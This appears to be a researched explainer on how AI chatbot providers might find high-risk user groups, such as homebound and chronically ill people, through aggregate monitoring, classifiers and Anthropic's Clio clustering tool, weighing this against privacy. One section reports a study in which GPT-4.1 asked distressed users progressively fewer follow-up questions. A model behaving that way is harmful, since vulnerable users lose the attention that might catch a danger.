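# Finding high-risk groups of AI chatbot users without mass surveillance

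## Why look for groups of users at higher risk, and what looking involves

AI chatbots are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to draft letters, write code, look things up, and talk about their health, money and relationships. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million regular users, and that one in four of them asks about healthcare in any given week.

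A bad answer does little harm to most chatbot users. It may do great harm to a few, and some groups are probably more likely than others to be among them. Two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* summarised in 2025, found that most people treated ChatGPT as a tool like any other, and that the reasons for concern were among the 10 percent who spent the most time using it. Some people use a chatbot heavily because they live alone, have a long illness or cannot easily leave home, and so have few other places to turn.

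A provider, the company that runs a chatbot, can overlook users at higher risk if it watches only averages. To find them, it has to study conversations that are among the most private records a company can hold. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that they may be among the "most personally sensitive accounts" a person ever has. Outsiders mostly cannot study these conversations. A Virginia state document, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), describes the evidence on chatbot harms as still developing but the harm to some users as extreme, and urges legislators to close the information gap between the companies and everyone else.

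A *high-exposure group* is a set of users whose risk of harm is well above average because of heavy use, personal circumstances or both. The practical question is whether a provider can find such a group from patterns across many accounts, without prying into individual users' lives.

### Exposure, vulnerability and harm

*Exposure* is how much contact a person has with a chatbot and how much depends on that contact. It increases with hours of use, dependence on the chatbot and a lack of other sources of help. *Vulnerability* is anything in the person's own situation, such as illness, isolation or a crisis, that makes a mistake more damaging or harder to recover from. *Harm* is the damage that actually occurs, such as from a wrong dose or a hospital visit put off too long. A person can be highly exposed and highly vulnerable without ever coming to harm.

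Exposure and vulnerability tend to overlap. Only a small number of people engage emotionally with ChatGPT, but they are among its heaviest users, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Heavy ChatGPT users tend to be more lonely, suggests research*. It is still worth distinguishing the two, because high exposure is not evidence of poor judgement. Someone who cannot easily leave the house, for example, has fewer chances to ask a pharmacist, a colleague or a neighbour a quick question, so they ask the chatbot instead.

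OpenAI profiles Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare and severe clotting disease. His insurer refused to pay for a treatment that his clinician had recommended. He used ChatGPT to find studies and case reports, produced a literature review with citations, appealed, and won in arbitration. Between appointments, he used the chatbot to track his lab results and prepare questions for specialists. Companies choose such stories to make their products look good, but this one describes a man who relied heavily on ChatGPT for a serious medical problem and acted shrewdly in his own interest.

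Dependence can also be deliberate. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) reports answers from 645 people recruited through an online campaign to keep GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and through a forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Among users with a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. About 90% had looked for a replacement, and about 95% of those had found no other AI model adequate. Both authors declare that they belong to the campaign, and people indifferent to the model had little reason to answer, so the percentages can't be generalised to all disabled users. The answers still suggest that some people settled on the chatbot after trying alternatives.

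### An invented service

Real monitoring systems are hard to compare because they differ in size, in what they count and in what they publish, so the table uses an invented example. Suppose a chatbot service has 10 million weekly users, who hold 100 million conversations a week. Of these users, 20,000 are homebound and chronically ill, and they average 40 conversations a week each. Suppose also that 5% of this group and 0.1% of everyone else suffer serious harm over the same period. The rest of the table is calculated from these numbers.

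| | Homebound, chronically ill users | Everyone else | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 20,000 | 9,980,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Conversations a week | 800,000 | 99,200,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Conversations per user | 40 | about 9.9 | 10 |
| Share who come to serious harm | 5% | 0.1% | about 0.11% |
| People who come to serious harm | 1,000 | 9,980 | 10,980 |

One in twenty of the homebound users comes to serious harm, but the group barely changes the service-wide average. If these users were as safe as everyone else, the service-wide rate would be 0.10% instead of 0.11%, and anyone reading a chart would take the difference for noise.

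The hypothetical group has four times as many conversations as other people but comes to serious harm fifty times as often. If every conversation carried the same small risk, the group would come to harm only about four times as often, so its conversations must be about twelve times as dangerous on average. The reason might be the subject of the conversations, the state the person is in, or the absence of anyone else who would catch a mistake.

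A provider that finds the group learns where the risk per person is highest, but the bottom row shows that about nine in ten of the people who come to serious harm are outside the group.

### What a provider holds

Providers do not directly record whether a user is homebound. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the public documents of five chatbot services and listed the data that ordinary use generates: messages and replies, uploaded files, voice recordings, account identifiers, timestamps, rough location, stored "memory", and flags from safety software. An earlier version of OpenAI's privacy policy (2025) lists the internet address, the browser type, the date and time of each request, and how the person interacts with the service. A provider can use the timestamps to work out how long sessions last and how often someone comes back.

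These logs measure hours of use well but measure other aspects of exposure poorly. For example, a late-night question is weak evidence that a person has nobody else to ask. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But if conversations were spread evenly over the day, 62.5% would fall outside those nine hours.

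If a chatbot user's vulnerability is visible anywhere, it is in what they write. Christakis contrasts a web search for "symptoms headache nausea" with a chatbot message in which the writer has been ill for three weeks, is terrified, has not told his wife and cannot afford a specialist until next month. That one message reveals illness, money trouble and a lack of support. *Chatbot Confessions*, an analysis of 100,342 shared conversations, found higher rates of privacy risk in extended exchanges than in brief ones, which suggests that the people who rely on a chatbot most may also reveal the most about themselves.

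*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model classified 21% of them as containing personal health information. This category is broad. Its largest part consists of people giving their age, sex or occupation to frame a health question, and only about one in six of the health conversations described active symptoms. More than three-quarters of the donors were under 35 and only one was 65 or over, so older homebound people hardly appear in the data.

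A system can also infer illness from text that never mentions it. In an article from Stanford University (2025), the privacy researcher Jennifer King imagines a person who asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly dinner ideas. The system classes that person as health-vulnerable, the person starts seeing advertisements for medicines, and the information might end up with an insurer. The inference could also be wrong, since the person might be cooking for a diabetic guest.

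Memory is another source. ChatGPT keeps notes about a user that carry over from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable system for compiling them. In the older version of the feature, Zaman and Hoque found health information in 41% of 7,051 memory entries. In more than 95% of cases, the user hadn't asked ChatGPT to remember anything in the message just before the entry. Searching these entries would be an easy way to look for chronically ill users, but it would wrongly include some people who had only had a cough, because the feature tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits.

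Harm is the hardest thing for a provider to observe. Missed doses and hospital admissions happen offline, and when a user stops writing, the logs look the same whether the person has died, recovered or moved to a competitor.

### Three levels of looking

A provider can study these data at the level of the whole user base, a group, or one person. Studying the whole user base or a group is *aggregate monitoring*, which describes many users together and names no account. Studying one person is *individual detection*, which flags a conversation or an account. Software processes people's messages in both cases, but the output differs, and so does what someone can do with it. Surveillance ordinarily means watching particular people in order to act on them. In a looser sense, people are also under surveillance when they have reason to think that their words go into some record and they change what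 they write as a result.

Studies of **the whole user base** produce totals and shares. For OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, software categorised 1.5 million conversations and no researcher read a message. OpenAI's monthly Signals statistics come from samples of 100,000 messages and are also protected by *differential privacy*. This method adds enough random noise to the counts that the published figures would look nearly the same whether or not any one record had been in the data. A number called epsilon sets how much difference one record can make, and a smaller epsilon allows less.

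How well a privacy guarantee protects a person depends on what counts as one record. Signals protects a single message, which is a form of *record-level privacy*. A homebound user of the invented service holds about 170 conversations a month, each with at least one message, so a guarantee for one message covers only a small part of what that person contributes. *User-level privacy* covers everything one person has contributed, but it requires more noise.

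Nobody could use the Signals tables to act on a particular person, so they are not surveillance in the ordinary sense. They are also not much use for finding homebound people, because the published categories put questions about health, fitness, beauty and self-care in "Practical Guidance", along with tutoring and how-to advice. A group that accounts for 0.8% of all conversations would not be noticeable in such a broad category.

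Sometimes an analyst knows in advance which group to count. OpenAI counted health messages from "hospital deserts", places more than thirty minutes' drive from a general hospital, and found more than 580,000 a week in the United States. When the group isn't known in advance, software can search for one by *clustering*. It extracts *facets* from each conversation, such as its topic, language or number of turns, and then groups conversations whose summaries are similar in meaning. This might reveal a cluster that nobody had thought to look for, such as conversations about running dialysis at home. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for conversations with Claude.

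Data about a very small group can identify its members. Analysts therefore set an *aggregation threshold*, the minimum number of accounts or conversations that a group must contain before anyone may see it. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, researchers in one large study could get results only for groups of 100 or more users. OpenAI's hospital-desert figures, by contrast, go down to 32 messages from Connecticut in a sample month. A bare count like that reveals little, but 32 messages could come from a handful of people or from one, so adding a column that names the illness could reveal private health information. The choice between counting accounts and counting conversations matters most for heavy users. In the invented service, an average homebound user holds 40 conversations in a week, so a threshold of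 30 conversations would let through a "group" of one person, which a threshold of 30 accounts would prevent.

Looking for high-risk groups can threaten privacy even when the output names nobody, because staff may be able to trace a group back to the accounts in it. Anthropic lets a restricted team do so when a cluster suggests that users are breaking its rules. A finding can also affect people it doesn't name. Pardis Emami-Naeini, a computer scientist interviewed in Duke University's *Dangerous Helpers*, points out that someone who seeks mental health support from ChatGPT in an area with few mental health services is not hard to identify. And if people came to believe that homebound chatbot users were unstable, employers or insurers might treat all of them worse. *Group privacy* is a group's interest in avoiding that sort of exposure or stigma.

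Surveillance in the looser sense is also possible. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test of how much private information leaks through summaries of conversation groups, warns that people may stop seeking help if they fear their sensitive questions could appear in published analytics, even aggregated ones. It also warns that overly restrictive analytics hinder safety monitoring. Looking at groups is useful because a provider can often act without a list of names. If it learned that people managing an illness at home were getting wrong answers about drug interactions, it could correct those answers for everyone.

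Flagging one person's account is surveillance in the ordinary sense, whatever the motive. If the flag is meant to help, it is also *protective profiling*, which means inferring a person's vulnerability from data about them in order to help or shield them. Whether that aim justifies the surveillance is a separate question. Some monitoring of individuals already happens. Altman wrote that automated systems would monitor for serious misuse and that threats to someone's life might go to human reviewers. Christakis found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations.

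A *classifier* is software that decides whether to raise a flag, and it can make two kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's misuse classifiers produced false positives when they flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics. They also produced false negatives, sometimes missing forbidden content when the user had asked for a translation. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a trait whom a classifier wrongly flags. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who really have the trait, and for a rare trait it can be low even when the false positive rate is low. The invented service has 499 other users for every homebound, chronically ill one, so occasional mistakes among the 499 can easily outnumber the correct flags.

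Flagging a user correctly can also cause harm. Emami-Naeini's team interviewed 21 people who used general chatbots for mental health support. Some who had experienced domestic violence had avoided specialised mental health apps so as not to alert their abusers, and some participants worried about a partner's access to their ChatGPT information. A safety message on a shared account could reveal what such a person was hiding. In the survey by Duchesne and Xu, 86% of current GPT-4o users felt monitored or censored when ChatGPT automatically switched them to another model, and 77% had begun to avoid personal or difficult topics. The sample is the same self-selected one, so these rates are weak evidence, but a provider that relies on what people write to notice when they are in trouble may miss those who avoid such topics.

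Better software would not remove the difficulty either. A classifier that identified the 20,000 homebound users without error would still flag 19,000 people who come to no serious harm along with the 1,000 who do.

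## What studies show about isolated, chronically ill and homebound users

In the invented service, homebound, chronically ill users come to serious harm fifty times as often as everyone else. That ratio is an assumption and isn't based on real data. Researchers have mostly studied loneliness and emotional dependence, in people they recruited for using chatbots rather than for being ill. The main examples are two 2025 studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One used software to look for emotional content in real ChatGPT conversations, and the other was a month-long experiment.

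### Software that looks for emotional cues

For the first study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers. Each is a written instruction for a language model to answer yes, no or unsure to one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name for the user. Five broad classifiers run first, covering loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty cover narrower cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, and each runs only if a related broad classifier returns yes. This saves computing on the many conversations with no emotional content, but a narrow cue goes uncounted if no related broad classifier returns yes.

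The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking aloud with the chatbot. They compared "power users," who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used the feature. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so the power users were a far more extreme group than, for example, the heaviest tenth of users.

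Power users of ChatGPT triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. Emotional use was still unusual among them. Of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Each classifier fired regularly for the tenth of users who triggered it most, and for a few people it fired in more than half of their conversations.

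The team used a survey to check the classifiers. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from power users, and the two groups answered similarly. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. For about 400 people, the team could compare survey answers with conversations, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. The classifiers therefore detect something about how people relate to the chatbot, but this falls short of detecting isolation, and even further short of detecting illness.

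No researcher read the conversations, but the software attached its labels to each user's internal identifier so that the team could follow people over three months. Although the published results are aggregate monitoring, the working data were labels on individual conversations and accounts, which is what individual detection produces. Phang and colleagues had checked each classifier on only a small set of examples, and they offer the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise descriptions of single conversations. Scattered errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people, but averaging can't correct a wrong label on one account.

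### What the trial randomised

The second study was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and received $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to a daily task that was personal, impersonal or left open. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people who completed the trial. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

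Phang and colleagues initially reported that people in the voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment can bias the comparison, because the assigned mode may itself change how long people chat. The current version of the trial's own paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from the mode or the task. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

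Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially drawn to it, also tended to report more dependence and problematic use. The trial did not randomise these attitudes or the amount of use, so it can't show that either caused the worse outcomes. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start and socialised less, but the trial had no comparison group that didn't use chatbots, so it can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

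The relationships were also weak. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Phang and colleagues report three coefficients for contact with other people, and the last column shows their squares.

| Measures compared | r | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact at the start, and time spent on ChatGPT | −0.09 | 0.8% |
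| Time spent on ChatGPT, and change in contact | −0.217 | 4.7% |
| Contact at the start, and change in contact | −0.069 | 0.5% |

People who began with less social contact spent slightly more time on ChatGPT, and people who spent more time on it tended to lose contact. However, those who began with little contact tended to gain some. The likely reason is regression to the mean. Someone who scores unusually low once will usually score nearer the average the next time, whatever happens in between.

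To find isolated people, a provider would rely on the relationship in the top row, which is tiny. A participant's time on ChatGPT would have revealed almost nothing about how isolated that person had been beforehand. The link may be stronger in ordinary life, where people choose their own topics and severe isolation may be more common than among paid volunteers.

### Whether loneliness or heavy use comes first

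Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Something else, such as an illness that keeps a person at home, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and people whose social use had increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. However, the second finding rests on a single question about feeling isolated. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection.

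*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the study's four surveys, but only 979 answered all four. The researchers also asked about major life events, and Hedrih's examples are moving house, a breakup, a new relationship and becoming a parent. If the surveys did not ask about falling ill, the study could not rule out illness as a common cause of chatbot use and loneliness.

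A second year-long study suggests that early use has only a small effect. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive use at the start predicted lower well-being at the end only indirectly, by predicting continued intensive use, which was associated with lower well-being. This indirect path had a coefficient of −0.03. If one person's early use was one standard deviation higher than another's (roughly the typical distance from the average), this path would make their later well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower.

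Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to displacement, meaning that people who talk to chatbots spend less time with other people. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. The explanation also fits homebound people poorly, because illness has already cut their time with others and may have left little for a chatbot to displace.

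Experiments that randomise whether people use a chatbot give a cleaner test of whether chatbot use makes them lonelier. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The word-game group provided the comparison without a chatbot that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

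*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion does relieve loneliness. But the relief may not last, and other activities may provide as much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which university students were less lonely after talking with a randomly chosen fellow student, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote in a journal. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on the experiment, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. The same article reports that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

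Overall, the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. The direction hardly matters for finding a high-exposure group, since heavy use is a clue either way, but it matters a great deal for what the provider does next. Limiting heavy users' time would help if the time itself harms them, but if loneliness comes first, it would take something away from people who have little else.

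### People who have little other help

*Engagement-Optimized Care*, an interview study by Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), examines how people end up in that position. They interviewed 18 American adults who already used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Most had begun with practical tasks, such as work or planning, and drifted towards personal matters without noticing. One had given up therapy partly because of the cost, and others had lost both their therapist and their friends when they moved. A remote worker with few outside contacts relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". Some had friends but did not want to burden them.

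These users valued quick replies, freedom from judgement and help putting feelings into words. They also described dependency and a chatbot that took their side too readily, and many kept using it despite knowing the risks. For most of them, the chatbot filled gaps in other support rather than replacing it. Apparent overreliance in a usage log may therefore reflect a lack of other support. Participants were recruited through flyers, TikTok and community networks, so the study explains how such reliance develops but can't show how common it is.

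Chatbots may also respond differently to people in difficulty. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and with the companion services Character.AI and Replika. They used questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness to sort each service's users into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. GPT-4.1 asked higher-risk users fewer follow-up questions than lower-risk users. In a separate comparison over four weeks of repeated use, it asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions.

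A chatbot that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to learn that someone has stopped eating or has no one to call. This is one way conversations with a vulnerable group could be more dangerous on average, a condition the example of the invented service depends on. But Chu and colleagues call the comparison between risk groups exploratory, and they did not measure whether anyone came to harm. The grouping also depended on questionnaire scores, which a provider would not normally have.

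*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The most common subject was trouble with self-control, including dependence, relapse and attempts to cut down, which made up about 39% of the posts in the final categories. One person described about a year of dependence during a period of isolation, which ended in guilt and shame after a disturbing reply. People go to such forums because they already think something is wrong, and Reddit provides no information on their age or health. The posts therefore show that some isolated people come to regret their use, but not whether isolated people are more likely to regret it than other users.

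### Illness, disability and life at home

Medical research comes closer to studying isolated, chronically ill and homebound users, and much of it concerns benefits. Several of the studies tested voice assistants, the software in smart speakers, rather than AI chatbots.

Illness seems to increase chatbot use. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports on interviews with 20 patients aged 34 to 79. Most had started using AI before their diagnosis, and 60% said they used it more afterwards. People with long-term conditions benefit partly through better access. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier studies, cites research in which raters judged chatbots' advice on managing a condition to be at least as thorough as clinicians' written material. Patients called the tools convenient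 but worried about unreliable information and the lack of human contact. Most of this evidence is based on people's own impressions.

Disabled people use chatbots for many things besides health. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* summarises 18 interviews in which writing and working out ideas were the most common uses. Other studies it reviews found deaf and neurodivergent people using AI to communicate, and blind people using it for household chores and finding their way around. These uses suggest that someone whose illness causes severe fatigue might benefit even more from a tool that drafts a letter or shortens a long document, but none of these findings measures that benefit.

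The evidence on AI as company comes mainly from older people who live alone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 291 of them, in which frequent use of an AI smart speaker was associated with reduced loneliness. It also describes a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic muscle or joint pain. Two groups followed routines with a voice assistant twice a day, and one group's routine was enhanced. Loneliness fell significantly in the enhanced group, and depression scores fell in both. Because everyone had the assistant, depression scores might also have fallen without it.

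An older review, *Voice-Activated Virtual Home Assistant Use and Social Isolation and Loneliness*, reports that people with health or care needs who spent most of the day alone described their voice assistant as company. They may be the closest match to the homebound group, but voice assistants at the time mostly carried out short commands and could not hold long conversations as modern chatbots can.

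There is no direct evidence on homebound chatbot users. The case that they face unusual risk depends on four claims: people who can't leave home have less contact with others, people with less contact are lonelier, lonely people use chatbots more, and heavy use goes with worse outcomes. Each claim is plausible but has exceptions. For example, a hombound person who lives with family may be neither isolated (having few contacts) nor lonely (feeling that they have too few). Old age isn't good evidence of risk either. *From digital companionship to capability building* points out that many older people use these tools to learn or solve everyday problems and do not want company from them.

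Loneliness research also misses bad medical advice, the most obvious danger for someone who is seriously ill. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* cites a review in which 88% of the studies that tested language models on medical tasks reported some incorrect or incomplete output, and nearly half reported unsafe output. Because these are percentages of studies, they don't show how likely a particular reply is to be wrong, and newer models may do better. Research on patients with chronic illness also often evaluates only the chatbots' answers. In *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, Xiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) assessed whether three chatbots gave safe and suitable support, but not what happens to the patients who receive it.

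### Signals a provider could observe

Time spent is the easiest signal to measure. Phang and colleagues found that it predicted emotional use better than any other factor they examined, but it is a poor guide to loneliness. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict how lonely they were. Its user types ranged from socially fulfilled people who depended on the chatbot to lonely people who used it moderately. A search for heavy use could therefore miss lonely people while flagging socially fulfilled ones.

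The purpose of use seems to matter more. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially when it was intensive. People with small social networks were more likely to use the service for companionship. A provider that counted only hours could not distinguish companionship from other uses. In the invented service, the heaviest tenth of users contains a million people, so even if all 20,000 homebound, chronically ill users were among them, they would make up 2% of that tenth.

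Many of the cancer patients used AI more after their diagnosis, so a change in how often someone uses a chatbot might be more informative than a high level of use. However, a new job or an approaching exam could cause the same increase. Phang and colleagues tracked power users over time and found that emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, but rose in a small group. They could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

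**Emotional content** has a more direct link to loneliness. In the trial, participants who were lonelier at the start triggered the emotion classifiers more often. But in an earlier test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones, so a provider that did not separate the two would partly be finding people who prefer to use voice. Fiction also causes errors, because a classifier could easily flag a user because of a role-play character's despair. Chu and colleagues kept only 145 of 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika after removing very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

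Mentions of illness do very little to narrow the search for high-risk users because, according to the survey of older adults and ChatGPT, chronic conditions affect 80–90% of adults aged 35 and over. A message about being unable to leave the house would be more specific, but someone with a broken leg might also write one, and many homebound people may never mention it because it is nothing new to them.

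The last candidate is **dismissal of other help**, such as writing that there is no point in seeing a doctor or that nobody else will listen. It points to a lack of support more directly than hours of use do, but the interviews by Vecchione and colleagues show that it can have many causes, including cost, shame, a recent move and tired friends. Most of these have nothing to do with being ill or homebound. Relying heavily on a chatbot also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting other help. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed patients at a German hospital clinic. Of the 100 who described how they used chatbots, 17 mentioned turning to one in situations such as acute distress or suicidal thoughts, and all of them were seeking psychotherapy at the time.

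Combining signals would help, but the group is so small that the combination would have to be extremely rare outside it. Suppose that heavy use, emotional content and dismissal of other help appeared together in half of the invented service's homebound, chronically ill users and in only 1% of everyone else. The provider would flag 10,000 people in the group and 99,800 outside it, so only about one in eleven flagged people would belong to the group.

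## Clio: grouping Claude conversations by topic

A provider that flags users by a combination of signals has to decide in advance which signals matter. Anthropic built Clio in 2024 to work without a preset list of signals. The software takes a large sample of conversations with Claude, sorts them into thousands of groups by subject and gives each group a title. An analyst can browse the titles without reading the conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. The 2024 paper on Clio is still the fullest account of how it works.

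### From a conversation to a cluster

First, Clio extracts a set of attributes, called facets, from each conversation in the sample. It computes simple facets, such as the number of messages, without an AI model. For the others, Claude answers questions such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, wrote these answers in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.

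Clio groups conversations by these short answers, not by their full text. If a housebound man asks for help with a letter to his insurer, the answer about the task will probably mention the letter but not that he is housebound.

Next, the software turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions. Clio uses 768 numbers for each answer, none of which has a readable meaning on its own. The table shows a simplified version with two invented numbers per summary. The first measures how medical the summary is, and the second measures how much it concerns writing a letter.

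| Summary | Medical | Letter | Group after round 1 | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about side effects of home dialysis | 9 | 1 | A | A |
| Asked whether two heart drugs interact | 8 | 2 | B | A |
| Wanted a letter appealing an insurer's refusal to pay | 6 | 8 | B | B |
| Wanted a cover letter for a job | 1 | 9 | B | B |
| Wanted a letter of complaint to a landlord | 2 | 8 | B | B |

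Clio forms the groups with a standard method called *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the software picks k starting points as centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats until no item changes group. In the table, k is 2 and the starting centres are the first two rows. In the first round, the dialysis question is alone in group A and the other four summaries form group B. Group B's centre then moves to the average of those four, (4.25, 6.75). The drug question is closer to the dialysis question than to that new centre, so it switches to group A, and no summary changes group after that.

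The insurance appeal stays with the other letters, although its writer may be seriously ill. K-means puts each conversation in exactly one group, even if it is partly about illness and partly about paperwork. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, span several topics.

A larger model then writes a two-sentence description and a title of up to ten words for each cluster, based on 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. The outside examples help it choose a title that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. Finally, Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to a parent category, level by level, until a few dozen categories remain at the top.

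An analyst can move down this hierarchy from general categories to specific ones, or compare clusters by another facet, such as language. Anthropic found that conversations about ageing populations and elderly care were more common in languages other than English.

### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio has four layers of protection in its ordinary research mode:

1. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
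2. Clio discards any cluster that has too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that names the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. A final check, the *auditor*, uses a model to read the finished names and descriptions and remove any that are too specific.

The second layer is an aggregation threshold that counts both accounts and conversations, so one heavy user can't form a cluster alone.

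The auditor scores each description from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the description could identify one person or a few people, and a score of 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand. Anything scoring 3 or more passes. The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is. One example in the auditor's instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person.

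A cluster about homebound dialysis patients would therefore probably pass the auditor, as long as it named no town or clinic. This makes Clio useful for finding a vulnerable group, but the auditor does nothing to protect that group from stigma. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that aggregated data could violate group privacy. Its 2026 appendix does not count most findings about large anonymous groups as privacy harms, and leaves group privacy to the people who design and approve each study.

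None of the four layers mathematically guarantees privacy. Differential privacy is hard to apply to the descriptive text Clio produces, so Anthropic relied on testing instead.

### What the 2024 tests measured

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set of 19,488 conversations on 18 worrying topics, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures, accuracy was 84%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material and part to overlap between the topics.

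The test was easier than finding a small vulnerable group. Each topic had about a thousand conversations on average, all designed to be about that topic. Homebound people may write about anything, and will mention their situation only some of the time.

Anthropic's staff compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries of them. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, and 93% of those for conversations that safety software had not flagged. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there.

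In the privacy test, an automated auditor scored material from 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which meant they contained private information. After summarization, the share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

The auditor had been 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. But the same kind of model wrote the summaries, named the clusters and scored the results, so one weakness could affect several layers, and Anthropic warns that failures may be correlated across stages. Anthropic also reports the number of conversations in the audit but not the number of clusters, so it is hard to judge how rare a leak would have to be to escape the test.

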